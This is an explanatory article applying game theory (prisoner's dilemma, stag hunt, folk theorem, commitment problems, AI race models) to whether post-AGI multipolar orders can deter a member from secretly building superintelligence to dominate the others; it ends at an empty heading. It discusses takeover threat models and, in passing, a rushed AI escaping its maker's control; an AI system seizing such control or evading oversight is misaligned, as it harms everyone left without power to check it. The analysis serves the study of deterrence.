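# Which post-AGI social orders resist defectors who build more powerful AI

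## The question, and the game theory needed to follow it

Several companies and governments are developing AI systems that do more of people's intellectual work every year. *Post-AGI* refers to the time after AI can do nearly all of that work (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whoever first controls a superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone else. If power in the post-AGI world starts out fairly evenly spread, will it stay that way when anyone who shares that power could try to build more powerful AI than the others have?

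Suppose ten actors, some companies and some states, have AI of about the same strength. All ten want to avoid a race to superintelligence, because hurried work on such systems could go badly wrong and because nine of them would lose. They agree that nobody will train a system above a set size. A year later, the head of one of the ten calculates that a secret project using a tenth of the organisation's computers would pass the limit in about eight months. If the others find out in month two, they will cut off its supply of chips or do something worse, but by month nine they may be unable to do anything. The head also suspects that somebody at one of the other nine is making the same calculation.

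The agreement among the ten is an *order*, a lasting arrangement of who holds power, what the members may do and what happens to those who break the rules. A *defector* is a member that breaks the order's restraint by building more powerful AI to dominate the others, as an actor does when it starts the secret project. The defector wants a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of all the others and keep it. The *point of no return* is the moment after which the others can no longer stop the defector. It may come well before the defector controls anything, perhaps in month six, when its AI can already defend the project against whatever the others might try.

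An order is *multipolar* if several actors, like the ten here, hold comparable power and none can control the rest. An *egalitarian* order is a multipolar order whose members actively keep power roughly equal, for instance by requiring any member that outgrows the others to share its computers. The ten are not yet egalitarian, because their agreement caps one kind of system but does nothing else to keep their power equal.

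Researchers have held workshops since 2025 on which post-AGI arrangements could last. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced the first, whose organisers hoped to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". There, on 14 July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that care only about replicating and consuming resources, and Liam Patell argued from evolutionary game theory that competition between just two states can leave their citizens' welfare intact. David Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, was not reassured, and said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there".

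For the second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* assumed that people will be able to control or align advanced AI and asked what comes next. One keynote, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), contrasted a world under a single AI, where the problem is at least familiar, with a world of trillions of AIs, which hardly anyone has explored. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the call for a third meeting in Berkeley in May 2026, returned to the search for good stable states.

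*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, considers futures in which competition pushes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen, much as it once spread agriculture. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. He finds it difficult to see what else would. A lone defector is a narrower worry than competition in general, but the same three conditions are the obvious candidates for stopping one. Seeing what each would have to achieve requires a little game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

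### Two games: when defecting pays and when it only feels safer

The table covers just two of the actors, A and B, who can each hold back or build. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5, for building alone), R for reward (3, for joint restraint), P for punishment (1, when both build) and S for sucker (0, for holding back alone). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A does better by building whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.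 Mutual building is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

With ten players, it also matters how much harm a single defector can do. In many group dilemmas, one free rider does little harm. If one household skips its share of a common task, for example, the others are barely affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) covers a more harmful type, which the philosopher Philip Pettit highlighted under the name "foul dealer". In his main example, disarmament, everyone is better off if all disarm than if all stay armed, but one holdout can subjugate the rest, leaving them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The nine honest actors in the story face this danger. If all ten had raced, each would at least have had some chance of keeping up.

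But the temptation to build alone may not exist. If each actor believes that a rushed superintelligence would probably escape even its maker's control, then building alone is worth less than shared restraint, and the game becomes a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
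|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now R is the largest payoff. Joint restraint (both hunt stag) is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts hare. This makes hare the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. A should hunt stag only if it believes B will do so with probability at least 3/4.

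Having more players makes this much harder. If the stag needs all ten hunters, and each of the other nine turns up independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 97% before hunting stag is worth the risk. So even ten actors who all sincerely prefer restraint could end up racing out of mistrust. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, they need good evidence about one another and little punishment. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of these two games the players are in, that is, whether T is larger than R.

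### Repetition, and how patient the players must be

Real actors decide repeatedly whether to keep holding back, and they can respond to what the others did before. The simplest strategy that responds to past behavior is *grim trigger*, in which an actor holds back until the other side builds, then builds in every later round.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round's payoff counts relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now, and a payoff of 10 in the round after that is worth 8.1. One can also read δ as the chance that the game continues for another round, with almost no change to the mathematics.

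Suppose B uses grim trigger. If A always holds back, it receives R in every round, and the sum is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A builds now, it receives T once and then P for ever, because B never forgives:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

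**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

A gains nothing by waiting to defect, because it faces the same comparison in every round. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and defection 14, so A holds back. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so A defects and the agreement breaks down.

The formula also suggests why AI is a hard case. The temptation to defect in an ordinary trade dispute is a few percent of somebody's market, but with AI it may be control of everything. If T rises from 5 to 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 97/99, or about 0.98, so only very patient actors would hold back.

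Secrecy has a similar effect. The derivation assumed that B sees the breach after one round. If the *detection lag*, the time between a breach and its discovery by the others, is k rounds, the defector collects T for k rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs and a lag of eight rounds, δ has to be at least 0.92, up from 0.5.

The threat of punishment also deters defection only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, everybody builds in that round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Restraint in the round before then earns nothing either, and the same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round. A race to superintelligence may have something close to a last round, because a defector who wins outright can remove the actors who were supposed to punish it.

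### The folk theorem and credible threats

Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain cooperation. By the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour in an endlessly repeated game. More precisely, if the game can produce a set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs when δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this covers permanent restraint, at 3 each, and restraint half the time. Permanent building is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that restraint *can* be stable among patient players who watch one another, but not that they will ever reach it.

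An equilibrium can also rest on a bluff. Suppose the nine announce that they will bomb the data centres of anyone who breaks the agreement. If everybody believes them, nobody breaks it, and the nine never have to act. But if somebody did break it, bombing might start a war that would leave each of the nine worse off than a bad bargain with the defector. If they would then rather bargain, the threat is empty, and a defector who sees this will break the agreement.

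Reinhard Selten's *subgame perfection* (1975) rules out such bluffs. It requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if all goes well. Grim trigger meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma, because once both sides have switched to building for ever, neither can gain by holding back alone. The better-known strategy *tit for tat* (hold back first, then copy the other side's last move) generally fails. If one of two tit-for-tat players builds once by mistake and the other retaliates, they then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0. If the other lets it pass, they return to 3 each. With the payoffs above, a player with δ over 2/3 prefers to let it pass, and so would not want to carry out the threat to retaliate.

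In a group, sanctions and sabotage burden the members who carry them out, but benefit everyone who wanted the order to survive. Each of the nine would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to the other eight. A *second-order free rider* is a member that keeps the rules but leaves punishment to others. If enough members are like this, a defector can get away with a breach that everybody saw and condemned.

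### Evolutionary stability

So far the players have been calculating. Many developers and many AI systems may behave more simply, by copying whatever has been paying off. For populations like that the useful idea is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*: one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. *Invasion* means the spread, or success, of a new strategy that starts rare among players who follow the established one. John Maynard Smith, who developed the idea in biology, gave it a precise form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out. Write V(x, y) for the payoff to a player using x against a player using y. Strategy *i* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *j*,

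1. V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i), so the newcomer does no better against the natives than they do against each other; and
2. if those two payoffs are equal, V(i, j) > V(j, j), so the natives do better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other.

Suppose the members of a large population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once with each partner. At first, everyone holds back. Then builders appear and make up 1% of the population. A member who holds back now earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97 on average, while a builder earns 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96. Others copy the builders, and restraint dies out. Holding back fails the first condition for evolutionary stability because V(build, hold back) is 5 and V(hold back, hold back) is only 3. Building is evolutionarily stable because a lone member who holds back among builders gets 0, while builders get 1 from each other.

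In the stag hunt, by contrast, if a share ε of the population hunts hare, the hare hunters earn 3 each and the stag hunters earn 4(1 − ε). The stag hunters earn more as long as ε is below 1/4. A society of stag hunters can thus withstand a few defectors but still collapse if more than a quarter of its members defect at once.

The second condition matters when newcomers tie with the natives, because a tie lets them spread by chance and then profit from meeting one another. Such ties are unavoidable in repeated games, since some newcomer can always behave exactly as the natives do. No strategy in a repeated game therefore fully passes the test. The definition also fits large populations better than a group of ten actors, one of whom might take everything in a single move.

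### Three questions for any order

Whether the members calculate or copy, three questions decide if an order can resist a defector.

1. **Does a lone defector gain?** This is the comparison of T with R, made as if nobody would punish. If building alone leaves the builder worse off, because defence is strong or because the new AI would be as dangerous to its maker as to anyone else, the order needs only enough mutual trust to keep its members from racing out of fear. If building alone pays, everything hangs on the other two questions.
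2. **Do the others see it before the point of no return?** A long detection lag raises the patience that restraint requires. A lag that runs past the point of no return makes patience irrelevant.
3. **Will those who must punish do so?** They need the means to hurt the defector by more than it stands to gain. They also need a reason to use those means once the breach has happened, when punishing is costly and each of them would prefer that somebody else did it.

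## Why threats fail when a successful defector removes those who would punish it

Grim trigger and the folk theorem both assume that the other players can still punish a player later, whatever it does now, but a defector who gains a decisive strategic advantage takes away their power to do so.

If building alone could leave the other side unable to respond, a successful builder in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would get 5 in every round instead of just one. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 50, compared with 30 for restraint and 14 for a defection that the other side punishes. Defecting is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 44%. More patience raises this threshold, but never beyond 50%, so an actor that believes it has a 60% chance of success will defect however patient it is.

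### A model in which the loser cannot come back

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who compete in every period for a prize worth Y. Nobody can enforce a promise to disarm, so each spends e on arms every period, whether or not they fight. If they settle, they divide the prize and face each other again in the next period. If they fight, a share φ of that period's prize survives and the winner takes it. The loser is permanently eliminated, so the winner collects all of Y in every later period and needs no arms.

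Suppose the rivals are equally strong and would split the prize evenly. Settling for ever is worth

(Y/2 − e)/(1 − δ)

to each of them. Fighting now gives each an even chance of φY in this period and Y in every later one, less this period's arms:

½[φY + δY/(1 − δ)] − e.

Settling is at least as good when the first expression is no smaller than the second. The future prizes cancel, because half of Y for certain is worth the same on average as an even chance of all of it. This leaves

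(1 − φ)Y ≥ 2e × δ/(1 − δ).

On the left is what fighting would destroy, once. On the right is what the two of them would spend on arms in all later periods if they kept the peace. Solving for δ shows that fighting is better whenever

**δ > (1 − φ)Y / [2e + (1 − φ)Y].**

McBride and Skaperdas reached the same threshold in a more general model, with the two sides' separate arms costs in place of 2e. In their model, the rivals can differ in strength, and one can buy the other off. The threshold then does not depend on either side's chance of winning, because the stronger side gets a larger share in the settlement.

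Suppose the prize Y is 100, e is 30, and fighting destroys 30 of the prize, so φ is 0.7. Settling is then better than fighting only if δ is below 30/(60 + 30), or 1/3. If there is no future (δ = 0), settling gives each side 20 and fighting gives 5. At δ = 0.5, settling is worth 40 and fighting 55. At δ = 0.75, settling is worth 80 and fighting 155. Peace therefore requires patience to be below a threshold, rather than above one as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

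For the ten AI developers, e would cover everything a member spends on staying safe from the others, such as inspectors, protection against theft and its own defensive AI. The model gives a reason to keep these costs low, since the threshold approaches 1 as e approaches zero, but only if members' shares follow their strength. If an egalitarian order fixes equal shares regardless of strength, a very patient member prefers to fight when its chance of winning exceeds ½ − e/Y, which is 20% in the example and only 50% even if e is zero. A secret head start could easily push a member's estimate of its chance above 50%.

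The cost of keeping peace may also rise as rivals give the future more weight. When McBride and Skaperdas let the rivals choose how much to arm, both armed more as this weight, δ, increased, because the winner's prize grew. When half the prize survived a fight, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubled their arms spending.

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) had already found, in a different model of conflict, that waste increases with the weight rivals put on the future. Waste also increases with their initial resources, how fast those resources can grow and how effective conflict is. Advanced AI would probably raise at least the last two.

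### What people did in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students in Los Angeles, using the numbers above. In each match, two students chose between "split" and "flip". If both split, each earned 20 points per round. If either flipped, a computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in that round and got nothing afterward. The students chose once per match, knowing the chance that each round would be followed by another.

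| Chance of another round | Students who chose to flip | Pairs who settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

The theory predicts flipping in both of the lower rows, since both continuation chances are above 1/3, and the small difference between the rows was not statistically significant. About a third of the students chose to split when the future was long, but this rarely led to peace because one flip was enough to cause a fight. The continuation chances came from Pedro Dal Bó's experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a longer future made people cooperate *more*.

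The students had no chance to build trust or threaten one another, so the experiment shows only that most people follow the payoffs when the result of a fight is permanent. The theory also left out some threats, because McBride and Skaperdas considered only strategies that depend on the current situation alone, which excludes grim trigger. They accepted in their 2009 working paper that if such threats could support a peaceful equilibrium, it would probably coexist with the violent one for some discount factors.

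*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) closed much of this gap. It models two states that can make any threat they would actually carry out, and it assumes that diplomacy always finds the best available equilibrium. If neither state can eliminate the other, the folk theorem applies as usual, and the states can live in peace without arms once the discount factor δ reaches 2/3, even if war destroys nothing. But if the winner of a war sometimes gets the chance to remove the loser permanently at a fixed cost, very patient states cannot keep the peace, because eliminating a rival is worth more to a state that cares more about the future. They cooperate until such a chance arrives, then fight one war, and the winner holds everything afterwards.

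### The commitment problem

If fighting is wasteful, the two sides should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes don't. One is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength. The other, which applies even when both sides have full information, is a *commitment problem*: a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

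Fearon illustrated this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to keep the peace.

The problem is worse when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide a resource worth 1 in every period, and A makes the offers. If B rejects one, they fight at a cost of c each, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ today and a higher p₂ from tomorrow. Once A is strong it will offer B only what B could expect from fighting a strong A. The most A can do to keep the peace today is to hand over the entire resource for one period. Fearon showed that B will still fight if

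δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For example, suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 today to 0.7 afterwards, and c is 0.2. At δ = 0.7, fighting today is worth about 2.13 to B. Taking everything today and being in a weak position afterwards is worth 1.56, so no offer can prevent the war. At δ = 0.3, the values are 0.80 and 1.07, so a deal is possible.

An AI developer near superintelligence is in A's position. It might promise the others a generous share of what the new system will produce, and they might all prefer that to a fight. But once the system works, nothing forces the developer to keep its promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this case and finds a significant risk that rivals will attack before one state reaches superintelligence. The same fear motivates proposals for preventive sabotage of AI projects.

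*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces three kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power: preventive war against a rising rival, pre-emptive attack where striking first brings an advantage, and war over something that itself confers power, such as high ground on a border. A race to superintelligence could combine all three, with computer chips as the high ground. If power shifted slowly, the stronger side could concede a little at a time, and the weaker side would risk little by waiting to see whether the concessions continued. Powell also describes another cause of war, which is that deterring an attack forever can cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. The rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model fight for this reason, although neither is in decline.

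Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's prediction with the numbers just given. One group of 36 students had a 0.7 chance of continuing after each period, and another group of 36 had a 0.3 chance. The first time through the matches, the two groups rejected opening offers about equally often. The second time, the 0.7 group rejected 63% and the 0.3 group 51%, a difference that could still be chance. The difference was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, of which the 0.7 group rejected 61% and the 0.3 group 35%.

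The results changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the amount of fighting did not match it. The theory predicts no fighting when the future is short, yet half the opening offers failed, partly because proposers offered less than it predicts. Students came closer to the prediction with experience, which is some reason to expect it to apply to governments and companies with expert advisers. However, Tingley told every student exactly when power would shift and by how much, while rivals in an AI race would have to guess.

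### Why the folk theorem does not cover permanent leads

Economists have extended the folk theorem to *stochastic games*, in which the players' moves can change the conditions under which they go on playing. These conditions, called the *state* of the game, might be each firm's technical know-how or which player is stronger. Prajit Dutta proved the first such theorem in 1995, and others later extended it to players who see one another's moves imperfectly. As *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains, all these results require that, as the players become very patient, the payoffs they can reach stop depending on the starting state.

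To guarantee this, the theorems assume that no single player can block movement between states. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) makes this precise by assuming that, for any player and any two states, the other players can play in a way that gives the game some chance of getting from one state to the other, whatever that player does.

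One of their examples is an industry in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting. Today's leader may trail in ten years, so a firm that cares almost as much about the distant future as about next year cares little about who is ahead now. Its rivals will also have many chances to punish it for cheating.

Suppose a game has two states, "balanced" and "one member dominates", and the dominant member can stay dominant forever. From the balanced state, patient players might reach anything from permanent restraint to a permanent race, but once one member dominates, it takes everything. This difference remains however patient the players are, so Dutta's condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Restraint may still be possible, but it needs some other support.

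Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any game people play only once can be written as the first period of an endless game that then moves into a state it never leaves. A race for a permanent lead can therefore be as hard to restrain as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if the members have cooperated for decades.

### How likely the others must be to stop a defector

When punishment after a successful breach is impossible, only the risk of failure can deter. Let W be the value of winning to a would-be defector, C the value of complying and L the value of being caught in time. Each covers the whole future, discounted to today. If the others stop the defector with probability q, defecting is worth qL + (1 − q)W on average. The member complies if

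C ≥ qL + (1 − q)W,

which rearranges to

**q ≥ (W − C)/(W − L).**

This has the same form as the condition for grim trigger, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), but the chance of being stopped replaces patience (δ). With C = 100 and L = 0, the others must stop a defector at least 50% of the time if winning is worth 200, and at least 90% of the time if it is worth 1,000. The table shows how some changes to the order or its circumstances affect these requirements.

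| | W = 200 | W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 100 and L = 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Harsher punishment (L = −200) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A better life inside the order (C = 150) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| A 30% chance that somebody else wins first (C = 70) | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| A 50% chance that the winner loses control of its own AI, leaving it with 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Each of the three favourable changes helps a great deal when the prize is modest but much less when it is huge, and the order then depends mainly on catching nearly every defector. Mistrust weakens deterrence further because a member that expects another to defect has less to lose by going first.

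The ratio of W to C depends on what the member wants. A company director who wants to be rich may gain little from owning the whole world instead of a tenth of it. A government that fears its rivals, or a movement that wants everyone to live by its beliefs, may value the whole world at far more than ten times the value of a tenth. The order has to deter whichever member is hardest to deter.

Deterrence also depends on the defector's own estimate of q. The others might stop 95% of secret projects, but a leader who thinks they stop only 80% and values winning at 1,000 will still try. In a group of ten, the most optimistic member is likely to be much more confident of success than the average.

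A defector is punished only if the others both discover the breach and act on it. If they would discover it with probability 0.95 and then act with probability 0.9, the probability of punishment, q, is about 0.86, which is too low to deter a defector seeking the larger prize. Harsher punishments lower L, but they also lower q if the members dread carrying them out.

### Stopping it in time

Discovery helps only if enough time is left to respond. The order can stop a defector if

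**detection lag + response time < time to the point of no return,**

all measured from the start of the breach. The response time includes arguing over the evidence and agreeing on what to do, as well as the time until the action bites. If the secret project among the ten reaches the point of no return in month six, as before, and cutting off its chips takes three months to work, the others must discover it within three months. If they find it in month two, they can stop it by month five. If they find it in month four, they are a month too late, even if they all agree at once.

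Nobody knows these times exactly, so q is roughly the chance that the inequality holds, multiplied by the chance that the others act. Suppose they are sure to act and have a 30% chance each month of discovering the project. Over three months, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That is enough to deter a member who values winning at 200, but not one who values it at 1,000. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would take a monthly chance of about 54%. If faster AI research moved the point of no return up to month four, only one month would be left for discovery, and q would fall to 30%.

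Responding faster can help as much as monitoring better. If the members could shut off the chips within a month, they would have five months to find the project, and a 30% chance of finding it each month would give them an 83% chance overall. Models of competing AI companies also include detection lags, usually to study how long companies will hold back while they watch one another.

### If the winner can lose its lead

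Few victories in history were final. Caro-Burnett and colleagues list several losers who came back, including Napoleon, who returned from exile on Elba, and Iraq, which spent the decade after the 1991 Gulf War rebuilding its forces. A winner in AI might also lose its lead if its organisation split, survivors rebuilt in secret or somebody stole its methods.

In Caro-Burnett and colleagues' model, if an eliminated state has any fixed chance of returning in each period, however small, sufficiently patient states can once again live in peace without arms. The winner's control then lasts for a limited time on average, and punishment follows when it ends. A very patient state gives almost no weight to a limited period of control. In terms of Dutta's condition, the game can leave domination whatever the winner does.

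This carries over to the deterrence condition. Suppose the winner has a chance γ of losing its lead each year, after which it is treated like a defector who was caught. The share of its discounted future that it spends in the lead is

w = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δγ),

so winning is worth wW + (1 − w)L instead of W. With W = 1,000, C = 100 and L = 0, the required chance of being stopped becomes:

| Yearly chance of losing the lead | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
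|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0 (defection no longer pays) |

Patience supports the order again, but only if the defector is likely enough to lose its lead. With a 1% yearly chance of losing it, δ would have to be almost 0.999 before defection stopped being worthwhile. Few people are that patient, though long-lived institutions or AI systems might be. McBride and Skaperdas also report that their result holds when eliminating a rival takes several victories, so having more than one round is not enough by itself to restore peace.

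The historical cases may also be a poor guide to γ. Napoleon came back because his enemies left him alive and lightly guarded, with supporters in France. A winner with superintelligence could watch for every attempt to rebuild, and would have strong reasons to. Even if its control eventually failed, the members it had defeated might no longer exist to punish it.

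## Many AI developers who copy what pays and punish one another

In the simplest social order, many developers of similar strength compete, copy whatever has worked for others, and punish those who break a shared norm. They have no treaty, inspectors or central authority. Since 2019, the computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied such populations with evolutionary models in which developers race for a large prize and the norm is to follow safety precautions.

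### The race model

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues pair up developers from a population of 100. The first in each pair to complete W development steps wins a prize B. In every round, each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE means following the precautions, which costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE is free and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The pair also share a small benefit b each round, in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a disaster with probability p and then loses everything it earned. If it plays UNSAFE in half the rounds, the probability is p/2.

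Developers follow one of three strategies. *Always safe* and *always unsafe* play the same move every round. *Conditionally safe* plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's last move, like tit for tat.

Playing UNSAFE is the closest thing in the model to defection, since the developer breaks the norm to reach a dominant position first. The match is loose, though, because safe developers also want the prize, and a developer that loses a race only misses the prize and can race again.

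Han and colleagues mostly use a race of 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The prize is so large that one can ignore the other payoffs. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds. If it avoids disaster, it gets 150 per round for beating a safe rival, or 75 for tying with another unsafe developer.

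| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 50 | 0 |
| **UNSAFE** | 150(1 − p) | 75(1 − p) |

A population of safe developers does better than a population of unsafe ones when 50 > 75(1 − p), or p > 1/3. For any speed s, the threshold for p is 1 − 1/s.

Which population emerges is a separate matter, because the developers learn by imitation. From time to time, one of them compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

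1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is how much more the other earns and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0.1, a developer copies somebody who earns 10 more with probability 73%, and somebody who earns 10 less with probability 27%. Very rarely, a developer tries a strategy at random.

What matters in the long run is whether a single unsafe newcomer is more likely to take over a safe population than a safe newcomer is to take over an unsafe one. In a large population, this comes down to risk dominance, as in the stag hunt: the winner is the strategy that does better against a rival who is equally likely to play either. SAFE passes this test when

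50 + 0 > 150(1 − p) + 75(1 − p),

which means p > 0.78. The general threshold is **1 − 1/(3s)**. The two thresholds divide the possible races into three zones.

| Disaster probability (s = 1.5) | Better for the average developer | What imitation selects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 ("innovation zone") | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 0.33 to 0.78 ("dilemma zone") | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Above 0.78 ("compliance zone") | SAFE | SAFE |

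The dilemma zone contains both games from the start of this reference, and the switch between them comes at p = 2/3. At p = 0.6, playing UNSAFE against a safe rival yields 60, more than the 50 from joint safety, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.75 it yields only 37.5, so the game is a stag hunt, and unsafe development spreads because it is the less risky choice.

An order meant to prevent domination also fails in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues recommend leaving developers alone there, because fast, unsafe development gives the highest average payoff. But that average counts the prize as a gain no matter who wins it. If the prize is control over everybody else, the order fails wherever imitation selects UNSAFE, which happens at every p below 0.78.

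The lower threshold also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which rewards finishing early even when both sides speed up equally. If developers cared about their total payoff from a single race, they would do better if both acted safely at almost any p, and imitation would select safety above p = 2/3 regardless of the speed advantage.

More competitors make unsafe development harder to stop, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Han and colleagues find that the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94 with five teams in each race, and their formula gives 0.98 with ten.

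Conditionally safe developers change neither threshold in a race this short. By the time one of them retaliates, its rival is half a step ahead and keeps that lead when both move at the same speed. Detection makes no difference either. Even if the others catch an unsafe developer in half of all rounds, it loses only its share of b in those rounds and still collects the prize.

Retaliation works much better in a very long race. Over a million steps, the same prize is worth so little per round that developers care mainly about b. Without detection, always-safe developers resist unsafe ones only if p is above 0.64, while conditionally safe developers do so whenever it is above 0.25. A race to superintelligence looks more like a short race, since most of the reward comes at the end.

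### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

If retaliating in kind comes too late, the developers might interfere with the race itself. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a *punisher*, which always plays SAFE but slows any rival that plays UNSAFE, starting from the next round. Punishing also slows the punisher somewhat. Real equivalents include reporting the rival to the authorities and refusing to work with it.

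The table shows how high the disaster probability must be for punishers to be risk-dominant over unsafe developers when punishment slows both sides equally. The thresholds are calculated from the model's payoffs with s = 1.5 and a 100-step race.

| Speed that each side loses | Disaster probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

In the last row, both sides stop. The punisher gives up its own chance of the prize to deny it to the rival, and the whole dilemma zone becomes safe. This strategy can spread even though punishing hurts the punisher, because punishers who meet one another never need to punish and so keep the full benefit of joint safety.

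Punishment works even better if it slows the punisher only a little. If the punisher loses 0.3 in speed and the target loses 1, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5, and the punisher wins the race. Punishment that slows the punisher this little also suppresses unsafe development in much of the innovation zone. Han and colleagues regard that as over-regulation, but it would be desirable in a social order meant to prevent domination.

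A *rewarder* speeds up safe partners by slowing itself down. This helps only if the partner gains more speed than the rewarder loses. If the partner gains 3 and the rewarder loses 1.5, rewarders are risk-dominant over unsafe developers above p = 0.44, and at p = 0.75 rewards leave less unsafe development than punishment does. If either number is smaller, punishment does at least as well. Rewards also make developers faster, which is a drawback if the goal is to hold AI development back. Rewarders stay rare, because an always-safe developer collects rewards without giving any.

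### How punishment wears away in peacetime

When nobody plays UNSAFE, punishers and always-safe developers behave identically and earn the same, so imitation favours neither. The share of punishers can then fall by chance until there are enough always-safe developers, who don't punish, for unsafe developers to spread. Han and colleagues find that in part of the dilemma zone this produces a cycle in which unsafe developers replace the always-safe ones, punishers replace the unsafe ones, and punishers then decline by chance once the unsafe developers are gone.

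The higher the risk of disaster, p, the fewer punishers the population needs to keep out unsafe developers. If punishers stop unsafe rivals completely, a lone unsafe developer earns nothing from races against punishers and 150(1 − p) per round from races against the others, while everyone else earns about 50. Punishers must then make up at least 17% of the population to keep it out at p = 0.6, 44% at p = 0.4, and 67% if there is no risk of disaster.

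If one developer in a population of 100 stops punishing, its strategy has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading to all the others by luck alone. In a group of ten, the chance is 1 in 10, so small groups lose their punishers faster. A company might close its monitoring team after several quiet years and do as well as before, and others might then copy it. If the team costs money, closing it leaves the company better off, and second-order free riding, in which developers leave the punishing to others, speeds up the decline.

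### Promises with penalties

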